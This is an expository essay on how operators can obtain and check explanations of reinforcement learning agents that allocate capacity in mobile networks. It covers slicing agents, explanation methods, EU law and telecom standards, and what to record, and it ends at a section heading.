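# Explaining the actions of reinforcement learning agents in communication networks

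## Learning agents that run networks and the demand that they explain themselves

A mobile network shares limited radio capacity among users whose needs change from moment to moment. This means deciding how much capacity each kind of traffic gets, which phone a base station serves next and which cell a phone connects to. Engineers have mostly handled these decisions with fixed rules and hand-tuned settings, and many still do. *Cells on Autopilot* (Illian, Khalili and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators typically rely on experience to manually set the parameters that steer phones towards one cell or another, and rarely adjust them as conditions change.

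Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which an agent, a program that observes the network and chooses actions, learns from a numerical reward which actions work well. In a study with real-world data, Illian and colleagues found that even a lightweight agent could beat conventional heuristics by 167% in the best case. Other researchers have built agents that divide capacity between services, manage handovers between cells or choose the bitrate of a video stream.

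An engineer can see what a learning agent did and what happened next, but can't read the agent's reasons from the thousands of unlabelled numerical weights in its neural network. Guo (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 6G*, argued that deep reinforcement learning agents in wireless networks cannot reach trusted autonomy unless they can explain their actions. Trusted autonomy means letting a system act without a person approving each step, while relying on it only as far as it is reliable.

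### How a reinforcement learning agent works

At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, which in a network is a set of measurements, and takes an action $a_t$. The network moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward $r_t$, a single number that scores the result. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the learned mapping from what the agent observes to the probabilities of its actions. Training searches for a policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

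$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its weight; with $\gamma = 0.9$, it keeps about 35%. An agent may therefore accept a poor result now for a better one later, and someone who looks only at the next few measurements can mistake a sensible action for an error.

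Two value functions measure these long-run consequences. $V_\pi(s)$ is the discounted reward the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its policy. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The difference $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

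In a small problem the agent can store $Q$ as a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Anyone can look up an entry, and changing one doesn't affect the others. Communication networks have too many states for such a table. Ninety measurements, each rounded to only ten levels, already give $10^{90}$ possible states. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which computes an output for any state, including states that never came up in training. But every state shares the same weights, so an update prompted by one situation can change behaviour in many others, and there are no separate entries for an engineer to look up.

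Some algorithms learn $Q$ and pick the action with the highest value, while others adjust the policy directly. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly, is widely used in Open RAN research. PPO raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. It also limits each update. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1, pushing it further does not increase the score that PPO maximises. If the band extends 20% on each side, raising the probability of a good action from 0.30 increases the score only up to 0.36.

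Lu and colleagues add that measurements reach the agent after sampling, averaging and transport delays, so it acts on partial and slightly old information about the network. Any explanation of its actions has to be based on that information.

### Open RAN and its two controllers

The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the operator's core systems. Equipment makers traditionally sold base stations as closed units. Open RAN splits each base station into software parts with open interfaces, so that programs from other suppliers can observe and control those parts.

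Two controllers host these programs. The near-real-time controller runs control loops that take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second, and its programs are called xApps. The non-real-time controller works on timescales above 1 second and hosts rApps. It also collects data, supports model training and sends policy guidance to the faster controller. An xApp, and therefore any agent running as one, can use only the measurements and controls that the base station exposes through the standard interface between them.

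### The slicing agent and an incident

A slice is a share of one physical network reserved for one kind of traffic. *EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that runs as an xApp and divides a base station's capacity among three slices. The broadband slice carries ordinary high-rate traffic, the machine-type slice connects large numbers of simple devices, and the low-latency slice serves applications where delay is harmful.

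The PPO agent's input comes from three key performance indicators (KPIs) for each slice: the transmission bitrate, the number of packets sent, and the size of the buffer in which packets wait for transmission to users. Ten measurements of each KPI for each of the three slices make 90 numbers. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress data into a form from which it can be rebuilt, reduces these to the nine numbers that the agent receives.

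For each slice, the agent then chooses how many of 50 resource blocks to reserve and which of three scheduling rules to use for sharing them among the slice's users. A resource block is the smallest unit of radio capacity that a base station assigns. The rules are round robin, in which users take turns; proportional fair, which weighs a user's current signal against the service that user has recently had; and waterfilling, named after a classic method of spreading power over channels of unequal quality.

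The reward is a weighted sum over the slices:

$$r_t = \sum_{l} w_l \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10} i_{m,\kappa(l),l}$$

Here $i_{m,\kappa(l),l}$ is the $m$-th measurement of the single KPI used for slice $l$, scaled to between −1 and 1. The KPI is the bitrate for broadband, the packets sent for machine-type traffic, and the buffer size for the low-latency slice. The buffer size has a negative weight $w_l$ because a full buffer means that packets are waiting. Fiandrino and colleagues compared a high-throughput agent, whose weights favour broadband, with a low-latency agent, whose weights favour the low-latency slice.

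Depending on the weights, the same action can raise one agent's reward and lower another's. To illustrate with invented weights, suppose that moving some blocks to broadband raises its scaled bitrate by 0.1 and the low-latency slice's scaled buffer by 0.2. For an agent with weights of 3 for broadband and −1 for low latency, the reward changes by 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1. For an agent with weights of 1 and −3, it changes by 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5.

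In a hypothetical incident, the high-throughput agent has reserved 30 blocks for broadband, 8 for machine-type traffic and 12 for low latency. At the next step it reserves 36, 8 and 6, and leaves the scheduling rules unchanged. Packets pile up in the low-latency buffer. A factory whose robots depend on the low-latency slice complains, and an engineer at the operator asks why the agent took six blocks from that slice.

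The reward weights partly explain the trade, since training favoured trades of this kind. They don't explain why the agent made it at this step and not the one before. The trigger could have been a surge in broadband traffic, a buffer that looked empty for a moment, or a faulty measurement, and the engineer would respond differently to each.

Fiandrino and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explanation. Interpretability relates a model's decision to its internal design, while explanation goes further and justifies, in terms a person can understand, how and why the model arrived at its output. For example, a tool might show the engineer that the fourth of the nine compressed numbers had influenced the action most. That interpretation would be true and precise, but the fourth number corresponds to nothing the engineer can look up or repair. EXPLORA, the method that gives the paper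 its name, instead links the agent's actions to changes in the KPIs.

### Guo's case for explanation

Guo wrote about radio resource management in general, before most of the Open RAN work. Guo observed that most deep reinforcement learning in that area used off-the-shelf algorithms and paid little attention to the radio problem itself. As a result, the engineers who monitor and configure the network could not understand the benefits and penalties that followed, such as added delay or energy use. Guo concluded that trusted autonomy requires agents that can explain their actions for "transparent human-machine interrogation". Interrogation requires more than a printed justification, because it implies that a person can ask a question, follow it up and check the answer.

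Guo proposes two conditions as a starting point for explainability. The output must be correct, and it must be based on the right features of the data and the right logic, where "right" means that they agree with human reasoning or experience. Guo concedes that the second condition is much harder to define.

Both conditions fit poorly with an agent like the one in the incident. The first comes from prediction, where the output can be compared with a true answer. Nobody knows the best split of 50 blocks at a given moment, because an action is good or bad only by its long-run consequences, which the operator can at best estimate. The condition also excludes wrong actions, which engineers most need explained. The second condition conflicts with Guo's own hope that machines might teach human experts something new, because an agent that has found a pattern no engineer knows about would fail a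 test of agreement with experience. It seems better to ask separately whether the action was good, whether the account of it is true, and whether a person finds the reasons acceptable.

Guo also rated 14 published uses of machine learning in wireless systems. Only a decision tree that predicts the quality of multimedia services got "High". The two Bayesian methods, one for cognitive radio and one for diagnosing faults in sensor networks, got "Medium". Most neural networks for signal processing got "Low" or "Very low". All three deep reinforcement learning agents, which handled power allocation, channel access and interference, got "None". Guo gives no procedure for measuring explainability, so the ratings are one expert's judgement. The ratings also describe agents as their designers built them. Guo says deep reinforcement learning has almost no explainability "in the DRL naive form", and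 spends much of the paper on ways to increase it.

### Whether testing can take the place of explanation

Read strictly, Guo's claim makes explanation necessary for trust, but the reasons given don't support a claim that strong. An operator can run the agent and the old rules under comparable conditions and measure delay and energy use without any explanation of the agent's reasoning. People rely on many things because of their results, including general anaesthetics, which doctors used for generations with only a poor understanding of how they worked.

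Guo mentions the worry that critics hold machines to a stricter standard than humans, who don't always have to explain themselves either. Guo replies that humans can at least attempt an explanation when someone asks, and machines need the same ability. This is a good reason to want machines to have that ability, but it doesn't show that relying on machines without it is unjustified.

Later surveys are less strict. In *Applications of Explainable AI for 6G*, Wang, Qureshi and colleagues (2021) argue that AI needs explanation only in high-stakes cases, because not every decision needs inspection. Lu and colleagues sketch tests that a learning-based controller might have to pass before certification. One covers explanation and audit. Others cover response time under load, limits on unsafe actions, behaviour during traffic bursts or when data are missing, and coexistence with other control programs.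 The list is a proposal, since Open RAN does not yet have a certification profile specific to deep reinforcement learning.

Suppose an agent makes one decision a second for a whole day, 86,400 in all, without a failure. By a standard statistical rule, the highest failure rate compatible with zero failures in $n$ independent trials is about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. The agent's track record after one day is therefore still compatible with about three failures a day. A month without failures would lower that limit to about one every ten days, which would be enough for many purposes.

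The calculation assumes that the future resembles the past and that decisions are independent of one another, and neither assumption fits networks well. Fiandrino and colleagues point out that designers usually train such agents offline, on data that may not match live traffic, so actions that were optimal in training can perform poorly in operation. Their own agents needed two and a half months of data collection on Colosseum, a large radio network emulator. The test scenario had seven base stations and 42 user devices, with positions taken from a real deployment in Rome. This set-up is careful by the standards of the field, but it covers only one city and two traffic patterns. Lu and colleagues also warn that a controller can meet its average throughput target while breaking the service guarantees of a particular slice.

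Engineers also have to decide what to do after a failure. A test record shows that such failures are rare, but it does not help them decide whether to replace a sensor, change the reward weights, retrain the agent, or leave everything alone because the action was right and the failure was bad luck.

So an agent that cannot explain its actions can still be trusted in some cases. For routine decisions under well-tested conditions, measured performance can be enough to justify relying on it. Guo's demand for explanations is most justified when conditions have changed since the tests, when failures are too rare or too serious to measure by counting them, and when someone has to find and fix a fault. Even then, an explanation is useful only if it is true and helps people better judge when to rely on the agent, and researchers have to measure whether it helps.

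### How far such agents run live networks in 2026

AI now operates inside commercial radio networks, though companies often don't disclose whether it uses reinforcement learning. The clearest case is link adaptation, the choice of transmission settings to suit a phone's current signal. Ericsson (2025) announced a first field test of an AI version with Bell Canada in April 2025. In March 2026, the company reported a trial with the Australian operator Optus of a system that has reinforcement learning as its "core technology" (Ericsson, 2026). Throughput per cell at the single trial site rose by more than 20% in medium to poor radio conditions. The companies planned a gradual rollout over the second half of 2026.

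The methods used in the larger trials are less clear. In May 2026, Ericsson (2026) reported close to 10% better spectral efficiency (data carried per unit of radio spectrum) and up to 15% higher downlink throughput in large-scale commercial trials on T-Mobile's live traffic in the United States. The announcement mentions a neural network but not reinforcement learning. Ericsson's *The RAN gets smarter* (2026) announced the launch of the wider product line in June and reported more than 15 deployments and trials worldwide. All these figures come from the vendor and its customers, and none of them shows whether an engineer could find out why the software chose a given setting.

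Unlike the slicing agent, link adaptation runs inside the base station, on a much shorter timescale than the Open RAN controllers. Soldati, Tatino and colleagues (2026), in *When AI has no time to think*, put its time limit at roughly 10 to 30 microseconds in mid-band 5G. To meet that limit, they train a neural network of about 115,000 parameters and then teach much smaller ones, down to 3,500 parameters, to imitate it. An explanation method that needs even a millisecond is too slow to run within the limit, so any explanation has to be produced afterwards from what the system recorded.

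Slicing agents are further from everyday use, partly because their platform, open RAN, is too. GSMA Intelligence's *Open RAN as 2026 looms* put the share of operators in the early phases of open RAN deployment at 22%, compared with 21% for open networking technologies in 2019. There has been some progress on the slower controller. IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout* reports that an rApp that reshapes antenna coverage in a live network raised downlink throughput by up to 8.9%, but again does not state that it uses reinforcement learning. In August 2026, Lu and colleagues still considered dependable large-scale control by deep reinforcement learning a challenge.

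Operators are cautious about handing over the final decision. Tomás (2026) reported in October, in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, that the company is moving towards increasingly autonomous networks but keeping human approval for critical changes. A person who has to approve such a change faces the same question as the engineer in the incident, but before the blocks have moved.

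## The questions an operator must be able to ask

An engineer may ask "why take six blocks from the low-latency slice?" before or after the blocks move. Either way, the engineer may want the measurements behind the action, the reason for taking the blocks rather than leaving the slice alone, or the general rule that the agent follows. A true answer to one of these questions can be useless to someone who meant another.

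Researchers who work on robots and simulated tasks have listed such questions. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, argued that an agent should be able to explain the choices in its plan, report its actions at different levels of detail, explain where events departed from the plan, and do all this in concepts that people use. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, built PolicyExplainer, a tool that answers three questions: why the agent takes an action, why it doesn't take another one, and when it takes it. They based these questions on earlier research into what people ask intelligent systems and on correspondence with three reinforcement learning experts.

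Neither list comes from network operators, who also need to know how certain a choice was and what the designers trained the agent to achieve. These two questions bring the total to eight.

| Question | What a complete answer contains |
|---|---|
| What did the agent observe? | The exact input at that step, with the source and age of each measurement, in units an engineer can look up |
| Why this action? | The few measurements that made the difference, the direction in which each one pushed, and evidence that changing them changes the action |
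| Why not that action? | A named alternative, with what the agent's choice gained and lost against it |
| When does the agent act this way? | A condition on the measurements, the number of past cases that fit it, and the number of exceptions |
| What was the expected result? | A forecast of each slice's KPIs over a stated period, to set against what happened |
| What would have changed the action? | The smallest realistic change in the measurements that leads to a different action, and what that action is |
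| How certain was the choice? | The probabilities of the leading actions, the range around the forecast, and whether training covered similar situations |
| What does the agent optimise? | The reward formula with its weights and discount factor, and anything the operator cares about that the formula leaves out |

### The incident, question by question

Suppose an incident record shows ten low-latency buffer readings of zero and a growing broadband buffer. (All the figures here are invented.) A buffer can read zero because no packets are waiting or because a counter has failed, and the engineer needs the source and age of the readings to tell which. These readings are also only part of what the agent observed. It received nine numbers compressed from 90 measurements, so a complete account of what it observed has to link those numbers to the measurements.

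The answer to "why this action?" might be that the empty low-latency buffer mattered most, followed by the growing broadband buffer. The engineer can check this by giving a copy of the agent a fuller buffer and seeing whether the action changes.

The engineer can take that check further with a counterfactual, a changed situation in which the agent would have acted differently. For example, the agent might have kept 12 blocks for the slice if four of the ten readings had been above 20 kilobytes. The engineer can then compare that threshold with the base station's own counters. The changed situation has to be realistic. Bitrate, packets sent and buffer size tend to move together, so changing only one may describe something that never happens in the network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and noted that counterfactual methods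 are under-represented. Developers will probably find fewer ready-made tools for this question than for most of the others.

The expected result is especially useful for finding the fault. If the forecast showed the low-latency buffer filling up and the agent took the blocks anyway, the engineer should look at the reward weights. If the forecast showed the buffer staying empty, either the measurements or the forecast was wrong, and new weights would not help. Langley and colleagues wanted agents to explain such gaps between plan and outcome, and even to propose what would have been better in hindsight, but they had in mind agents that search through possible plans. The slicing agent computes its action directly from its input, so a forecast of the KPIs has to come from a separate model.

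An operator can easily mistake the probability a policy gives an action for the chance that the action is right. Suppose the policy gave 0.46 to the cut it chose and 0.41 to leaving the blocks where they were. If the agent draws its actions at random from these probabilities, the 0.46 means that it would make the cut in about 46 of 100 identical situations, not that the cut has a 46% chance of being right. Guo adds that people tend to underestimate likely events and overestimate unlikely ones, and that they prefer a certain 100 Mbps to a 90% chance of 120 Mbps, even though the gamble averages 108 Mbps. This preference needn't be a mistake, because a customer with a guaranteed rate may lose far more from a failure than they gain from the extra 20 Mbps. That is a reason to show the engineer the range of likely results as well as the average.

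Suppose an operator asks "when does the agent act this way?" about an agent that cut the low-latency slice to six blocks or fewer at 212 steps in the past week. At 205 of those steps, the slice's buffer read empty while the broadband buffer was growing. Suppose the same condition also held at 40 steps where the agent made no cut. The condition then covers 97% of the cuts, but a cut follows it only 84% of the time, and an engineer who wants to set an alarm needs both figures.

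The last question has the same answer at every step, but it can reveal a problem that the other questions do not. The reward includes the average size of the low-latency buffer over ten readings, but not the longest time a packet waits, which may be what stops a robot. The agent could earn a good reward while breaking the factory's service guarantee. The formula also describes only what training favoured. The trained policy may fall short of it, or behave differently in situations that training did not cover.

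### Explanation as a contrast

The third question in the table, "why this action and not that one?", is contrastive. It compares what happened, called the fact, with what the asker had in mind instead, called the foil. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) takes this idea from Tim Miller, a computer scientist who reviewed research in philosophy and the social sciences on how people explain things to each other. Miller concluded that people's why-questions are usually contrastive, even when they leave the foil unspoken. He also described explanation as a social process in which one person passes knowledge to another, choosing what to say based on what the other already knows.

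The engineer's question has at least three possible foils. The agent could have left the slice at 12 blocks, taken the six blocks from machine-type traffic, or waited one more step. The growing broadband buffer explains why the agent didn't leave the slice at 12 blocks, but not why it didn't take the blocks from machine-type traffic, because broadband would have got its six blocks either way. Explaining that choice requires talking about machine-type traffic, which would have dropped from eight blocks to two.

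Naming a foil also keeps the answer short. If the agent can split the 50 blocks among the three slices in any way, there are 1,326 possible splits. Each slice can use any of three scheduling rules, which gives 27 combinations and 35,802 possible actions in all. An operator does not want to know why the agent rejected each of the others. But the system has to identify which foil the operator means. If it picks the wrong one, the operator gets a correct answer to a question they did not ask, which is one reason interrogation has to allow follow-up questions.

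A foil can also be a whole way of behaving. The factory might ask why the agent doesn't keep at least 12 blocks in the low-latency slice throughout every shift. To answer, van der Waa and colleagues construct a version of the agent that is biased towards following the asker's rule, simulate it and the original, and compare the consequences. Their shorter form of answer lists only the consequences unique to the agent's own policy, such as faster downloads and a fuller low-latency buffer. An operator deciding whether to grant the factory's request needs the longer form, which adds the consequences unique to the asker's rule, perhaps idle blocks and slow broadband in the evening.

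In a pilot survey of 82 people, participants tended to prefer explanations of the policy to explanations of a single action. The survey used a small grid game with traps and a monster, and it measured what people liked, so it is weak evidence about network engineers, but it does show that the scope of a question matters. Saulières sorts explanation methods by whether they address the whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action, and an operator should be able to choose among these. If the agent had moved the six blocks one at a time over several minutes, an explanation of any single step would have missed the problem.

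### When several agents share the network

In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) extended the "when" and "why not" questions to groups of agents and added the question of what the agents do under a given condition. In one of their examples, a flying robot can rescue a victim only together with a ground vehicle. When they adapted a single-agent method to explain when the flying robot makes the rescue, its answer included irrelevant details about a fire and an obstacle but left out the ground vehicle. Their own method first selects the agents and features that matter for the task, so its answer includes the ground vehicle.

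The same omission could mislead the engineer in the incident. Another xApp might have moved a group of broadband users into the cell just before the slicing agent acted. The agent would then have responded sensibly to the resulting surge, and retraining it would not fix the problem. A complete answer to "why this action?" therefore has to cover what other programs did.

The method of Boggess and colleagues requires someone to state in advance which agents need each other for which tasks. That is reasonable for a team of robots with a shared job. But programs from different suppliers may interfere with one another in ways that nobody has written down, and an operator would have to find those interactions in the data.

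### Who asks, and how long they can wait

People who ask about the incident will need different answers. The waiting times below for engineers are rough estimates based on the pace of the work.

| Who asks | What they mainly need to know | How long they can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer approving a change | The expected result, and why not leave things alone | As long as the change itself can wait |
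| Engineer during a fault | What the agent observed, and whether the situation is unfamiliar to it | Seconds to a few minutes |
| Engineer after a fault | All eight answers, over the whole period of the fault | Hours to days |
| Customer | Why the service failed, and whether it will happen again | Days to weeks |
| Regulator | What the agent optimises, when it acts this way, and evidence for both | A day for first facts, about a month for causes |

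An agent that acts once a second takes 300 more actions while an engineer waits five minutes for an explanation. During a fault, the engineer mostly has to decide whether to switch the agent off and go back to a fixed split. A quick, partial explanation is enough for that decision, and a full one can wait until service is back.

Langley and colleagues focused on the later stage. Their example is a military robot that summarizes its completed mission and answers a supervisor's questions at a debriefing. They considered this far harder than explaining individual choices as they come up, because the robot has to account for a long stretch of activity.

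Mishra and colleagues distinguish earlier visual tools, which help reinforcement learning experts debug the inside of a trained model, from PolicyExplainer, which is for people without that background who want to understand how the agent behaves. Network engineers don't fit neatly into either group because they know far more than a layperson about buffers and schedulers but often little about neural networks. The best answer for them uses KPIs and resource blocks freely and leaves out the neural network's internal layers.

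The factory's manager knows that the robots stopped but may never have heard of a resource block. Explanation is social, as Miller points out, so the operator's answer should fit what the manager knows. The operator also can't justify the cut by revealing other customers' traffic, which is confidential. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally allows one month to reply to requests about personal data. If the disruption is serious enough, the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours and a final report, including the likely root cause, about a month later.

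### Pictures, tests and sentences

Guo describes three ways an explanation could be presented to a person. The simplest is visualisation, which highlights the features of the data that led to the output, alongside well-known cases for comparison. In the incident, a screen could highlight the low-latency buffer and show an earlier step where the buffer really was empty and the agent made the same cut. An engineer can take that in within seconds, so it is suitable for use during a fault. It does not show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

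In hypothesis testing, a person states a claim about the agent and checks it against the agent's inputs and outputs. The claim may be that a certain feature matters, or that the output changes with an input in the expected way. For example, the engineer could test whether the agent always gives the low-latency slice at least as many blocks when its buffer is fuller and everything else stays the same. A single counterexample would refute this claim. These tests take longer and help only an engineer who already suspects something, so they belong in the investigation afterwards.

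Guo calls the third mode, didactic statements, "perhaps the ultimate form". The agent explains in natural language which data and which parts of the algorithm led to its decision. This suits the factory's manager, but it is an odd choice for the highest form if the aim is to question the agent. "The agent cut the slice because its buffer was empty" is easy to read whether or not it is true, and only hypothesis testing has a built-in check. Statements like this are best treated as a way to deliver an answer, and the engineer should be able to turn any of them into a hypothesis and test it.

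### What European law requires

Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision, but Article 22, the binding article on automated decisions, does not use the word. Recitals set out the reasons for a regulation. As *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains for a more recent law, they don't bind on their own, although courts and authorities use them to interpret the binding articles. Guo therefore overstated the law by citing Recital 71 and writing that the GDPR "requires machine learning algorithms to be able to explain their decisions".

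A narrower right to an explanation does exist, for fully automated decisions about a person that have legal or similarly serious effects. The research programme AlgoSoc derives it from Article 22(1) together with Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed a right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) in February 2025, in a case that began when a mobile operator refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The factory incident almost certainly falls outside this right, because a slicing agent divides capacity between kinds of traffic and the factory is a company. An agent's decision to slow down one named subscriber would come closer to being covered.

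The EU's AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, these include transparency towards users and human oversight. Users must be able to interpret a system's output, and its overseers must be able to override it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before these dates generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly.

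Most slicing agents will probably not count as high-risk even then. In critical digital infrastructure, the category covers only safety components, such as an AI fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives AI that optimises a network and adapts it to customers' needs as an example of a system outside the category. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines add that a safety component counts as high-risk only if the authorities have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity.

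Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, a component counts as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The seventh recital says that systems meant solely for performance optimisation have no safety function, but the second condition does not depend on function. If the factory sends emergency stop signals to its robots over the low-latency slice, taking six blocks away could injure someone. The Commission's examples still suggest that the agent is not a safety component, but an operator that sells slices for such uses shouldn't treat the matter as settled.

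Under the AI Act, people affected by the incident would have no right to an explanation from the operator, even if the system were classified as high-risk. Article 86 gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* excludes systems listed under point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure.

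### What telecom standards ask for

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, comes closer to the eight questions. It calls for documentation that lets a layperson understand the system's purpose, its data sources and who is liable for each part. It also defines a service that collects evidence about an action while the system runs, so that someone can later judge whether the action was valid at the time.

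ETSI accepts that recording every decision in detail could overload a fast system, so the documentation must identify which events the system logs. Each log record must contain enough to identify what triggered the event, and should include the time, the software versions, the hardware and the data involved. These details cover what the agent observed and part of why it acted, but not the alternatives, the forecast or how certain the agent was of its choice.

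The specification also requires designers to publish the system's expected accuracy, which it explains in terms of precision and recall, measures based on counts of correct and incorrect identifications. These measures suit a system that recognises dogs in photographs, but they are hard to apply to a slicing agent because nobody knows the correct split to count against. ETSI does allow other statistical measures. As with most technical standards, operators have to follow the specification only where a law or contract requires it.

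3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks, covers the explainability of machine learning in a clause of its draft report *TR 28.858 V0.3.0* (2024). The clause includes a use case on explaining individual outputs during training. A proposal to 3GPP for that report describes explainable machine learning as a process that lets people, such as operators, understand and trust a model's outputs. It distinguishes local explanations, which address why a model gave one particular output. Earlier draft text at 3GPP would have let the user of a model request such an explanation for a single prediction.

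These documents are studies of possible requirements, which suppliers do not have to meet. A local explanation, as 3GPP defines it, would also answer only "why this action?" for a single step. An operator who wants answers to the other questions has to require them in the purchase contract for the agent.

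## Why a trained agent has no ready answer, and what to record

A supplier can give those answers only if the information behind them still exists when someone asks, and by default most of it doesn't. The slicing agent turns its input into an action in a single pass through a neural network, then starts again with the next input. Several features of this process make the agent's actions hard to explain, but in most cases recording a little information at the time removes much of the difficulty.

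### No forecast, and one number for several aims

Polese, Bonati and colleagues (2021), in *ColO-RAN*, built the original version of the slicing agent from two small neural networks, each with five layers of 30 neurons. The actor network assigns a probability to each action. The critic network estimates the value $V(s)$ of the current state, which PPO uses during training to evaluate the actor's choices. Neither network forecasts bitrates or buffers, so an engineer who asks what result the agent expected gets at best the critic's estimate, a single number such as 40.

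Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that nobody can reliably work out from such a number which future the agent expects. In their example, an agent has two possible first moves, which lead to different places. The best route from each place ends in a reward of 2, so both moves have a value of 2, and that value doesn't show which route the agent would take. Similarly, faster broadband now and an emptier low-latency buffer later could have the same value for the slicing agent.

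Their solution is to learn the forecast alongside the values. During training, they keep a second table, $H$, with the discounted number of times the agent expects to reach each later state $s'$ and take each action $a'$ there. Training updates $H$ by the same rule as $Q$, so the two agree:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} H_{s,a}(s',a')\,R(s',a')$$

Here $R$ is the reward for each state and action. The equality is exact if both tables start at zero. Deep networks start from random weights, so the equality is not guaranteed for them. A table covering every combination of 90 measurements would be far too large, so a slicing agent would have to forecast a few KPIs instead.

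Running a simulation afterwards doesn't recover what the agent expected. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on too little data, and it stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated the risk of going over 21. A simulation would show the true risk rather than the overestimate that caused the mistake.

In *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) modified agents to predict the reward at each of the next steps instead of one total. Towers also retrained existing Atari agents to do this, so an operator may be able to add forecasts to an agent it already owns. However, the forecasts would describe the retrained copy, not the original.

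Without such changes, the operator can at least keep the critic running and record its estimate at every step. Comparing one estimate with the next shows when things went worse than expected:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the estimate falls from 40 to 35 after the cut, with a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.99. Then $\delta_t$ is 0.3 + 34.65 − 40 = −5.05, which means the outcome was clearly worse than the agent had estimated. If $\delta_t$ stays near zero while the factory's robots stand still, the agent's value estimates don't reflect the damage, and the engineer should check the reward formula and the measurements.

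The reward is also a single number, even though three slices contribute to it. With the invented weights from earlier, 3 for broadband and −1 for low latency, a rise of 0.1 in the scaled bitrate adds 0.3 and a rise of 0.3 in the scaled buffer subtracts 0.3, so the total doesn't change. The software already computes each slice's term before adding them up, so it only has to store them. The stored terms show the trade-off that occurred, but not the one the agent expected, because the critic learned only from the total. To provide expected values for each slice, the agent would also have to learn a separate estimate for each one in training.

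### Compressed inputs, and EXPLORA's trial of existing tools

Many tools for explaining neural networks score the inputs, which for the slicing agent are the nine compressed numbers. If the encoder (the compressing half of the autoencoder) produces three of these numbers separately for each slice, as Polese and colleagues' design suggests, a score can identify the right slice but can't separate the effect of its bitrate from that of its buffer.

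Polese and colleagues trained the encoder on data with random entries set to zero, to help the agent keep working when live measurements arrive incomplete. But depending on how the software scales the data, a missing reading and an empty buffer may produce the same input. The ten zeros in the incident could be either. To tell which, the engineer needs the raw measurements, with a mark wherever a reading never arrived.

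Before building EXPLORA, Fiandrino and colleagues tried two popular kinds of explanation tool on the high-throughput and low-latency agents, with different numbers of users and traffic patterns. The first was SHAP, which scores each input by its average contribution to the output. It identified very precisely which compressed number mattered most. It also showed that at steps where every input had a low score, the agent changed a scheduling rule after a change in the blocks. In one case, the agent moved broadband from waterfilling to proportional fair.

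Fiandrino and colleagues still found SHAP inadequate because it scored compressed numbers that an engineer cannot interpret and because it was slow. For experiments with four or more users, SHAP took 26 hours even on powerful graphics processors, while EXPLORA took 2.3 seconds on average.

The objection about speed is weaker than it looks. Each experiment lasted 30 minutes, with one decision every half second, for a total of 3,600 decisions. If the 26 hours covered all of them, explaining each decision took about 26 seconds. That is far too slow to explain every action as it happens, but an engineer investigating one cut could easily wait that long.

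The other tool was the decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of simple tests on the input. Fiandrino and colleagues used XGBoost, a program that combines many such trees, to predict the agent's action from the nine numbers. Across six configurations, the accuracy ranged from 18.74% to 58.52%, averaging about 36%. They had considered first explaining the agent, then tracing that explanation back through the encoder, but the trees were too inaccurate to explain even the agent.

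These figures may understate how much of the policy the trees captured. The test treated each action as a separate label, so predicting 36, 8 and 6 blocks when the agent chose 36, 9 and 5 counted as a complete miss. And if the agents drew their actions at random from the policy's probabilities, even a perfect copy of the policy would often have predicted the wrong action. When the most likely action has a probability of 0.46, no method can predict the draw more than 46% of the time. Researchers could compare the trees with the policy itself if they had a record of the probabilities.

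A trained encoder is a fixed function, so a tool like SHAP can treat the encoder and the agent as one model with 90 inputs. Fiandrino and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder removes the direct link between input and output that such tools depend on, but this is true only when the tool is applied to the agent alone. Treating the two as one model takes more computation, and the tool has to handle readings that rise and fall together. It is possible only if the operator has kept the 90 readings and the exact encoder.

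### Chance, and several choices in one action

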